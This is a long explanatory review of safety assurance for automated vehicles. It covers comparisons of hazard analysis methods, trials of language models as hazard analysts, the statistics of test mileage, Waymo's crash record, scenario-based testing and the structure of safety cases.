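These are averages over the three systems, and the paper gives shares rather than raw counts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the three methods differ significantly in effectiveness, though each average comes from only three lists. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two. The students rated all three methods about equally easy to use but found STPA more applicable to software than FMEA, although according to the paper's abstract there was no such difference.

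STPA took students about a third longer than fault trees, but they found nearly twice the share of requirements with it, so they also found more per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call fault trees and FMEA more efficient, because they took less time. Students using STPA spent 116 of their 120 minutes on average. Some may have stopped only because the session was over, in which case a longer one would have increased both STPA's lead and the time it took.

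The first column, which the paper calls "recall", shows each group's share of what the groups wrote down. Recall normally means the share of everything there was to find. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, but the sum would be higher if two groups had listed the same requirement and the total had included it only once. So either no two groups wrote the same requirement for the same set of brakes, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. The column then mostly shows who wrote the longest list, and a group can lengthen its list by splitting one requirement into three. Splitting doesn't raise a group's figure in the second column, which counts types such as "missing input" or "wrong output". There, STPA leads FMEA by only seven points.

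### One collision avoidance system, two analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), a case study from Lund University, found a much smaller difference between the methods. It examined a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years of industrial experience, applied FMEA without seeing the first one's results. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. By their own estimates, they took roughly the same time.

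The two analysts' lists differed more than the totals suggest. Only the FMEA analyst noticed that the car might fail to switch from automatic back to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the worksheet, and only the STPA analyst listed automatic braking for no reason. Neither recorded a hazard caused by human error, even though the driver can override the automatic braking.

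Sulaman and colleagues report 13 hazards found with both methods, 8 found only with FMEA and 9 found only with STPA. But the 13 are FMEA entries. In the paper's matching table they correspond to 11 STPA entries, because two STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. That leaves 11 hazards found only with STPA, rather than 9.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the fish in a lake from the number of marked fish in a second catch. With the double entries merged, the FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those, or 58%. If the STPA analyst also found 58% of all hazards, then the 22 that analyst found imply a total of about 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they missed about 8. On these figures, one analyst finds 50 to 58% of the hazards and two find 79%. These percentages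 are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that a hazard obvious to one analyst is no more likely to be obvious to the other.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The two results may be compatible, because Sulaman and colleagues at Lund compared hazards, while the Stuttgart students listed software requirements, which usually come from thinking through the causes of a hazard. The Lund researchers did see a clear difference in causes. The STPA analyst described them in more detail and covered more kinds, such as late signals. STPA may help analysts more in working out how the car could fail to brake than in noticing that it can.

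Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied four methods to automatic emergency braking. One of them, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), starts from normal operation. Analysts describe what each function needs and delivers, how much its performance varies from day to day, and how several ordinary variations could add up to an accident. On the shuttle, the camera might be a little slow on a grey day, the tyres a little worn and the passengers a little heavier than usual. Each is within limits, but together they could use up the 4 metres of stopping margin.

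Sun and Li evaluated the methods with a framework used in psychology and management research to predict whether people will adopt a technology, based on factors such as how useful it seems and how much effort it takes. Adoption matters because a method can't find hazards if engineers avoid it, but engineers can also like a method that misses many hazards. Sun and Li also discuss combining the methods, which is consistent with the Lund result.

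In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (2021), Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list a system's functions and work out what happens if each one fails or misbehaves. They considered each method's process, how well it handles interactions between parts of a system, and the requirements it leads to, and concluded that STPA was the better choice. Their criteria give weight to interactions, which STPA was designed to find, so their conclusion applies best to systems where interactions are the main worry, such as a shuttle full of software but probably not its door motor.

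The hazards found also depend on the analyst. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that five experienced engineers analysing the same system would draw five different fault trees. If so, a study with one analyst per method cannot separate the method's effect from the analyst's. The Lund study has this problem, and the Stuttgart experiment only partly avoids it, because just one group applied each method to each system. A better design would give the same braking system to, say, ten teams per method and check whether results differ more between methods than between teams using the same method.

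Finally, Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers wrote or took part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one, the developers compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported that it found all the same causes and more. In another, on a procedure that lets airliners change altitude over oceans, they identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Those may well be real gaps, but a fresh team usually finds something the first one missed, whatever method it uses. To credit STPA with the 19 requirements, a second team would also have to repeat the official analyses with the original methods.

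None of these studies checked whether the listed hazards were the ones that later hurt people. A list of thirty hazards for the shuttle is worse than a list of ten if only the shorter list includes the child behind the parked van. Researchers could compare the analyses companies wrote before launch with the accidents that followed, but Siddique notes that companies usually keep their incident databases closed because of liability and trade secrets. Even with full access, the records would show the analysts' misses much more clearly than their successes, because a hazard that the analysts found and the designers removed causes no accidents.

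### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis involves writing long tables, so engineers have tried giving the work to language models. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT look for unsafe control actions in an emergency braking system and compared the results with a published analysis by human experts. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but that experts working interactively with it might do better than experts by themselves. Later trials of models working alone were also disappointing. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPA and FRAM analyses of both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

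Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping and instrumentation diagram and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one by experts. The models scored above 86% on a measure of textual similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid, depending on the model. Textual similarity is a poor test here because nearly identical sentences, such as "the valve sticks open" and "the valve sticks closed", can describe opposite dangers.

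The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent, but an engineer must then read three to five scenarios to find each valid one, which costs far more. The models also proposed procedures, such as telling staff to check something, far more often than changes to the equipment. That would be a serious weakness in an analysis of the shuttle, which has no staff on board to follow a procedure.

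*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all about unintended drive force in a vehicle. Nine models were given the driving situation and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk and the ISO 26262 ratings. Another model graded the written answers against the experts' versions, and its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

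Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the malfunction leads to the accident. Wu and colleagues still describe the models' hazard descriptions as often plausible, which is consistent with the low scores because a plausible account can omit important details. In one of their examples, the experts describe a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description mentions a "straight urban road" but neither the slope nor the distance. The scenario as printed includes the distance but not the slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail that was missing from its input.

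The models did worse at rating risk. The most accurate, one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, chose the correct ASIL in at most 53% of cases. On a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, with only 0.26 out of 1. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few fixed rules, such as "severity is S3 if the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist". They tested each model with two kinds of prompt, and the rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability and 5 on the final ASIL.

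Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them underrate hazards more often. Among hazards that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, the share that the models downgraded to ordinary quality management rose from 15% to 41%. This error is dangerous because designers would then treat a real hazard as routine. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date, but a team would still need to test a newer model on the team's own past analyses before relying on its ratings.

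The models also rate some hazards too high. In another case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h when somebody crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1, since the driver has room to react, and arrived at ASIL B. A model chose C3, which gave ASIL D. For a vehicle without a driver, C3 is the usual cautious assumption, so the task would no longer include part of what the models do worst. It would still include rating severity and exposure, and judging whether pedestrians can get out of the way.

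Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that language-model tools are also known to invent standards and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool gives every command four empty slots, one for each way it can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a category, though it can still fill a slot with nonsense. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues do not compare these with an expert's list, so the totals are weak evidence of quality.

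They found that agreement between two models depends greatly on how it is measured. It rose by 43 to 61 percentage points when their software matched entries by meaning instead of shared words. Anyone comparing two human analyses also has to choose how to match entries, and the Lund researchers matched their two lists by hand.

Siddique worries more about how a model's draft affects the engineer who reads it. The reviewer mostly checks the entries already listed, because that task is bounded and progress is visible, while searching for missing entries is open-ended. The reviewer may also doubt a new idea because the model did not mention it. If the draft for the shuttle lists sensor faults and brake faults, the reviewer may correct every line and never think of the parked van.

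Siddique proposes that engineers write their own analysis first and only then ask the model what is missing, or that the engineers and the model work separately and the results are merged. Either approach takes more effort than correcting a draft and gives up most of the 60 to 80% savings in certification effort that some vendors advertise. Siddique bases the argument on general research into how people use automated advice and on a mathematical model, and the figure of 60 to 70% of reviewers' effort going into checking is an estimate. A study using the Stuttgart design could test the argument directly by giving some groups the model's draft at the start and others only at the end, and counting the hazards that appear in neither the draft nor the other groups' lists.

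## How much testing is enough?

Hazard analysis always misses some hazards, so developers also test. The most direct test is to run the system where it will be used and count how often people get hurt. This is practical for common, minor crashes, but measuring the rate of deaths takes more driving than developers can realistically do before launch, as a short calculation shows.

### The miles calculation

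If a vehicle is involved in deaths at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance is 37% at 1/r miles, the average distance between deaths, 14% at 2/r miles and 5% at 3/r miles. So a developer whose vehicle completes 3/r miles without a death can claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is below r, because a vehicle with a rate of r or higher would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

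*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of US human drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate for human drivers has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the required distance to 272 million miles.

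The same rule applies to the hypothetical shuttle, whose residual risk is one collision in five million trips. Confirming that figure in service takes 15 million trips without a collision. At 100 trips a day, one shuttle would need 411 years, and a fleet of 200 would need about two.

Injury rates take fewer miles to measure than death rates because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock put human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, just under 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an autonomous vehicle injures people no more often than human drivers do.

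Even a car with half the human death rate, though, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 272 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 431 million miles.

### Proving a modest improvement

Suppose a car's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Over 4.9 billion miles, human drivers would have 54 deaths at the 2025 rate, and the car would have about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by about 6.6, its square root. To show with 95% confidence that the car is safer, the gap between the two counts has to be 1.645 times that, or about 11, so this distance is just enough. Even then, the car has only an even chance of passing this test, because its count is about as likely to land above 43 as below. For an 80% chance, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles.

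| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths human drivers would have over the distance | Miles at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below the human one, with no deaths | 3 | 272 million |
| Show a rate below the human one, with one death | 4.7 | 431 million |
| Show a rate below the human one when the car is 20% better (even chance) | 54 | 4.9 billion |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 96 | 8.7 billion |
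| Show a rate below the human one when the car is 10% better (even chance) | 244 | 22 billion |

Halving the safety improvement to be detected more than quadruples the test distance needed, because the gap halves while the random scatter stays about the same. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. Waymo's record now shows that this is too pessimistic for injuries if a car is much safer than human drivers.

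All of these figures assume that the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new version every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. Even if there are no deaths in those miles, they show only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is eleven times the human rate. Starting again from zero after every update is too strict, since a change to the parking software doesn't affect most driving. But the formula gives no way to work out how many of the old miles still count, and a change to the software that detects people could make all of them less relevant.

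### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about the distance that RAND's calculation calls for. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
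|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That comes to about 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison leaves out that crash.

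The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look over 70% worse than it is.

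In the injury comparison, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two comparisons for underreporting.

Waymo did this analysis itself. It uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, publishes the data for others to check, and follows methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, and no federal rule requires a company to report it. Most competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them.

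In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, published an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the correction for unreported crashes. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, 64 Waymo crashes met or might have met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo, but this study too found a lower crash rate than for human drivers.

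The two studies' crash rates differ much more for human drivers than for Waymo. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo and 1.27 according to Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting matches where its cars drive more closely, but it adds a model that somebody has to check. Both studies still show a large reduction in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' figures.

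Some of the drop in injury crashes has nothing to do with good driving. The Waymo car was empty in nearly half of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen just as much as injury crashes.

The totals also obscure a smaller reduction in rear-end crashes. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Designers would want to know whether the cars brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, but they can't learn this from crash totals.

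Both studies compare Waymo with the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a deployment "safe".

### What follows about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles almost match the 272 million in the calculation, but they do not support a conclusion about deaths. The calculation requires that nobody has died and that the software has not changed. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

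A rough check supports this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts a fatal collision between two cars once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, on average. Waymo had none in the years studied, but that would happen about a third of the time even if its cars were just as dangerous as human drivers.

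Over 271 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes rises to six. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had at most one. If its cars prevent 80% of fatal crashes, it would have about a one-in-three chance of having two or more and failing the test. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths likely, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

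Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, since splitting it by version would leave too few miles for each. Researchers do the same with emergency braking systems, sometimes pooling data from several manufacturers. The pooled figure is a good measure of how safe the service has been so far. Waymo relies on pre-release tests to decide whether the next version is safe to release.

### Testing by scenario

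A company that has not launched yet has no record to analyse. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They use the term "approval trap" for building a system first and then trying to prove it safe by driving. In their illustrative figures, human drivers have 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system matches this rate would take 20 million hours without such an injury, or more than two years of nonstop driving by a thousand cars.

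Scenario-based testing divides the problem into parts that are easier to measure. A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Developers collect scenarios from everyday driving data, accident records and expert knowledge. They estimate how often each one occurs and describe how it can vary, such as in the distance to the van, the child's speed and whether the road is wet. A simulator draws specific values from these ranges and runs the scenario thousands of times. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to estimate risk from the results. The analyst multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and by the severity of the consequences, then adds up the products for all scenarios.

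For the shuttle, with three scenarios and invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Scenario | Occurrences per million trips | Chance of a collision | Chance that a collision causes a serious injury | Serious injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in clear view | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.02 |
| A child steps out from behind a parked van | 20 | 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.40 |
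| The shuttle brakes hard with a car close behind | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.46 |

The first row gives the residual risk the designers had already estimated. The case of the child behind the van is 10,000 times rarer than that of the ordinary pedestrian but contributes 20 times as much harm.

Now the designers make the shuttle slow to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles. In the simulator, the chance of hitting the child falls to 1 in 100 and the chance of a serious injury to 5%, so the second row drops to 0.01. But drivers behind the slower shuttle follow more closely. If this makes the third scenario 50% more common, its row rises to 0.06. The new total is 0.09, a fifth of the old one. Testing only the scenario with the child would have missed the extra rear-end collisions.

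Developers need far fewer miles for this because they are counting situations instead of injuries. They can count them before the shuttle exists, using a camera on an ordinary bus. Estimates for rare scenarios are still uncertain. Suppose the figure of 20 per million comes from two sightings in 100,000 recorded trips. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 2 to 72 per million, so the original total of 0.46 could be anything from 0.11 to 1.5, even if every other number is exact.

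The choice of scenarios matters too. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars do not repeat fatal human mistakes, but not that they avoid mistakes only a robotaxi would make, because human crashes include none of those. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore recommend testing common situations as well as challenging ones.

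### Building up from the parts

The company can divide the crash probability further. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for luck, they add one to each count and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about (1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3)/1,002², or 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, the company would need about 100,000 successful stops instead of 1,000 encounters.

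The reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, that would show only that double misses are rarer than about 3 in 1,000, a limit some 270 times the calculated figure. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the three sensors work in different ways, and their framework has a separate step for linked failures. An assessor should spend more time on that step than on the multiplication, since shared causes accounted for most of the risk in the shuttle's fault tree.

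### When to trust a simulator

The collision probabilities in the shuttle's table are only as reliable as the simulator that produced them. Op den Camp and de Gelder hold that test results count as evidence only if the developer has validated the tools behind them. These tools include the scenario database, the way scenarios vary, the track equipment, and the simulator's models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings. They do not say how to validate them.

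One way to check a simulator is to run the same scenarios in it and on a track, then compare the results. If the real shuttle stops in 8 metres and the simulated one in 7.9, the braking model is accurate enough. But if the simulated camera first detects a dummy at 14 metres and the real one at 12, the simulator overstates the detection distance by 2 metres, which is half of the real shuttle's 4-metre stopping margin.

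Engineers can check a simulator's collision estimates with physical test runs when collisions are frequent. A hundred runs with a dummy child are enough for a rough check of a 1 in 10 chance of collision. But checking a chance of 1 in a million, like the one for a pedestrian in clear view, would take three million runs without a collision. For outcomes this rare, engineers can only validate the parts of the simulation, such as braking, delays and detection distance, and then argue that the simulator combines them correctly.

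A simulator can also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies about how they test driving systems. The interviewees trust simulation more for planning and control than for perception, because shadows, reflections and the quirks of real sensors are hard to reproduce. One added that a trained model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's computer. A simulation that uses the original model therefore tests different software from what runs on the road.

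Companies test in steps, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go. They first test the software alone, then run it on the real computer, then connect a whole vehicle to simulated traffic, and finally drive on a track and on public roads. Each step is slower and costs more than the last, but it can reveal delays and hardware faults that earlier steps cannot. Engineers also go back to earlier steps when the software changes.

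### Scenarios nobody has listed

A sum over scenarios leaves out any scenario missing from the list. Werling and colleagues know of no method that would let anyone claim the list is complete, even for a system that only drives in traffic jams. They shorten the search by first listing only conditions that change the consequences of an error. Rain, for instance, may make the car brake too late, but in their view it doesn't change the consequences of braking too late, so they leave it out until they estimate how often the car does so.

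Sharing databases also helps, because a database from one country will lack situations that are common in another. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European research projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, that let users search several organisations' databases through a single interface. SYNERGIES is also developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers an operational design domain.

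Developers can also estimate how often a system will meet kinds of situation that testing has missed. If recent driving keeps turning up new kinds, many more are probably still to come. A standard way to estimate the share of future observations that will be of a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the shuttle's developers have recorded 50,000 encounters with other road users and sorted them into 400 kinds, 25 of which they saw only once. Then about 1 in 2,000 future encounters will be of a kind they have never seen.

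At ten encounters per trip, a million trips would include 5,000 unfamiliar ones. If 1 in 10,000 of these led to a serious injury, they would add 0.5 serious injuries per million trips, more than the three listed scenarios combined before the redesign. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, because developers can't simulate situations nobody has thought of. The estimate of 5,000 also depends on how finely the developers divide situations into kinds, and it goes out of date when the streets change, for example when the town adds a cycle lane.

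### How companies decide to stop

Interviews by Song and colleagues show how testers handle these problems under deadlines. The interviewees had concrete remedies for many of the difficulties in producing evidence, such as adding scenarios from road data, improving the simulated images and uploading vehicle logs to the cloud so that engineers can study them sooner. Failures that engineers cannot reproduce remain a nuisance, since they can neither diagnose them nor confirm a fix. None of the interviewees had a generally effective method for defining "safe enough" or for arguing that learned software is safe. Song and colleagues conclude that deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is a more fundamental challenge than producing more of it.

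Companies combine several criteria. One interviewee compares results with requirements the team wrote before testing, and two use measures of performance and scenario coverage. Two rely partly on experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough. Two others said that time and resources affect how much testing gets done. This is probably true in most companies, and is a good reason to set the criteria for stopping before the launch date is close.

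One company releases its system in stages, with a mileage target for each. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 injuries per million miles, a limit about four times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Two interviewees also look at whether the vehicle keeps behaving as expected as it accumulates miles. But by the same rule, 100,000 miles without a surprise are compatible with a surprise every 33,000 miles.

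The study is based on interviews with nine people, too few to represent the industry. The researchers found seven of them through their own contacts and relied on what the interviewees told them without inspecting any test records. None of the nine was based in the United States, so the study is a poor guide to how Waymo decides how much testing is enough. Still, the interviewees do this work themselves, at companies ranging from a handful of employees to more than 10,000, and the later interviews brought up few new themes. One interviewee regards the scenarios in certification tests as a minimum and the record of human drivers as the higher standard. Another organises the evidence into a structured safety argument but still finds it hard to say how safe the system has to be.

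## How do developers argue that a system is safe, and how do assessors check the argument?

A safety case explains in writing why the test results from a particular version of the shuttle justify letting it drive on a particular route. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. The arguments are needed because test results and hazard tables do not show by themselves that a machine is safe enough.

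The practice of writing safety cases spread after disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before an authority will approve them.

### A small safety case for the shuttle

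Suppose that a small bus with a driver would cause 0.3 serious injuries per million trips through collisions on the shuttle's route. The designers adopt this figure, invented like all the shuttle's numbers, as their limit. The part of the safety case that deals with collisions might look like this:

- Claim 1: Within its operational design domain, the shuttle causes at most 0.3 serious injuries per million trips through collisions.
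  - Argument: Add the injuries expected in the situations on the developers' list to those expected in situations missing from it.
  - Claim 2: Listed situations cause at most 0.1 serious injuries per million trips.
    - Argument: Adding up the estimates for all listed situations gives 0.09.
    - Claim 2a: The shuttle misses fewer than 1 in 20,000 pedestrians in its path. Evidence: 300 runs towards dummies on a test track, without a miss.
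    - Claim 2b: The shuttle stops within 8 metres from 20 km/h. Evidence: braking tests.
    - Claim 2c: The shuttle slows to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles. Evidence: speed records from trial runs on the route.
  - Claim 3: Situations missing from the list cause at most 0.2 serious injuries per million trips.
    - Evidence: a survey of 50,000 encounters, which suggests 5,000 unfamiliar ones per million trips, and an engineer's estimate that at most 1 in 25,000 of these ends in a serious injury.

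A full case would have further branches for passengers who fall and for a blocked ambulance entrance.

Claim 3 is the weakest step. The survey supports the figure of 5,000 unfamiliar encounters, but the 1 in 25,000 is only one engineer's judgement. With the earlier guess of 1 in 10,000, the risk from unfamiliar situations alone would exceed the limit. Confirming the engineer's figure by the rule of three would require 75,000 unfamiliar encounters without a serious injury, which would take a single shuttle centuries.

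Writing the case down is still useful, because the designers can see that more braking tests would not help. They could instead have the shuttle slow to walking pace whenever its software cannot classify what is ahead, since collisions at that speed seldom injure anyone seriously. The case would then also have to claim that the software detects when it cannot classify something, which is hard to show for software that has learned from data.

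### Two notations and a standard

An indented list works for six claims, but industrial cases are much larger, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams. One of the two cases in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) has 317 elements. It is for a cruise control system that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

The two common notations both draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. In Toulmin's model, every step from data to a claim relies on a *warrant*, a reason why the data support the claim. A claim may also have *rebuttals*, circumstances in which it is false despite the data. For the shuttle's brakes, the data are stopping distances from the test track, the warrant is that the town's streets grip the tyres as well as the track does, and wet leaves are a rebuttal.

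Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", drawn as a box. The strategy for supporting it goes below, followed by narrower goals and, at the bottom, "solutions", which are circles that refer to the evidence. Elements at the side give the context, such as the shuttle's route or the meaning of "acceptably safe". A small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support, such as claim 3.

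Hawkins recommends keeping arguments about risk separate from arguments about confidence. The shuttle's stopping distance directly affects whether somebody gets hurt, so it belongs in the main diagram, while the accuracy of the instruments that measured it belongs in a separate, linked argument. Mixing the two tends to produce long, rambling cases in which readers lose track of the main point.

The British consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use a version that limits authors to five kinds of step, called blocks:

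| Block | What the author does | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | "Acceptably safe" becomes "at most 0.3 serious injuries per million trips" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Injuries in listed and in unlisted situations |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent | The test shuttle's brakes stand in for those of the shuttle the town receives |
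| Calculation or proof | Works out a value | The sum over listed situations comes to 0.09 |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a result directly to a claim | The measured stopping distances |

Each step also needs a *side claim* that explains why the step is valid. For the substitution in the table, the side claim is that both shuttles have the same brakes. This assumption fails when the purchasing department switches to cheaper brake pads, and having to write it down gives the author a reason to check it.

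Neither notation determines which topics a case must cover, but the standard UL 4600 sets a minimum list for autonomous vehicles and similar products. Developers choose their own format and methods, but the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use in a given environment. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues concede in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that neither the standards nor their own approach is precise about how much evidence a case needs. A developer could therefore cover every topic on the list but support claim 3 with only one engineer's guess, unless an assessor objects.

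### What published frameworks ask of the developer

McDermid and colleagues at York set out a procedure that starts with the first concept of the machine. Its core, SACE, has eight phases. The developer describes the operating context, shows that the description is complete, and looks for hazardous scenarios within it. The developer then writes a *safe operating concept*, which outlines how the machine will stay safe in ordinary service, in a sudden rainstorm or after losing its radio link, and derives safety requirements and a design from it. The remaining phases cover failures of individual parts, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification.

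Each phase ends with an *argument pattern*, a GSN diagram whose blanks the developer fills in with documents from that phase. The first phase's pattern includes a claim that the description covers everything in the surroundings that may affect safety. The shuttle's designers could not honestly make this claim, because their operational design domain does not mention fog. Developers can use two companion procedures to look for errors in how the machine perceives its surroundings and for bad decisions it could make even if it perceived them perfectly. A third covers learned components, and engineers have used it more widely than SACE itself.

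Bloomfield and colleagues offer partly built argument templates instead of a full procedure. They wrote them for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and tried out parts of them on outside experts at two workshops. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor that guards against unsafe behaviour, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. The developer has to adapt each template, add the side claims that it omits for brevity, and answer the likely objections that come with it. The template for changes would suit a fleet that gets new software every six weeks. It requires the developer to show that each change is adequate and correctly implemented and deployed, and that the tools and procedures for making changes are sound.

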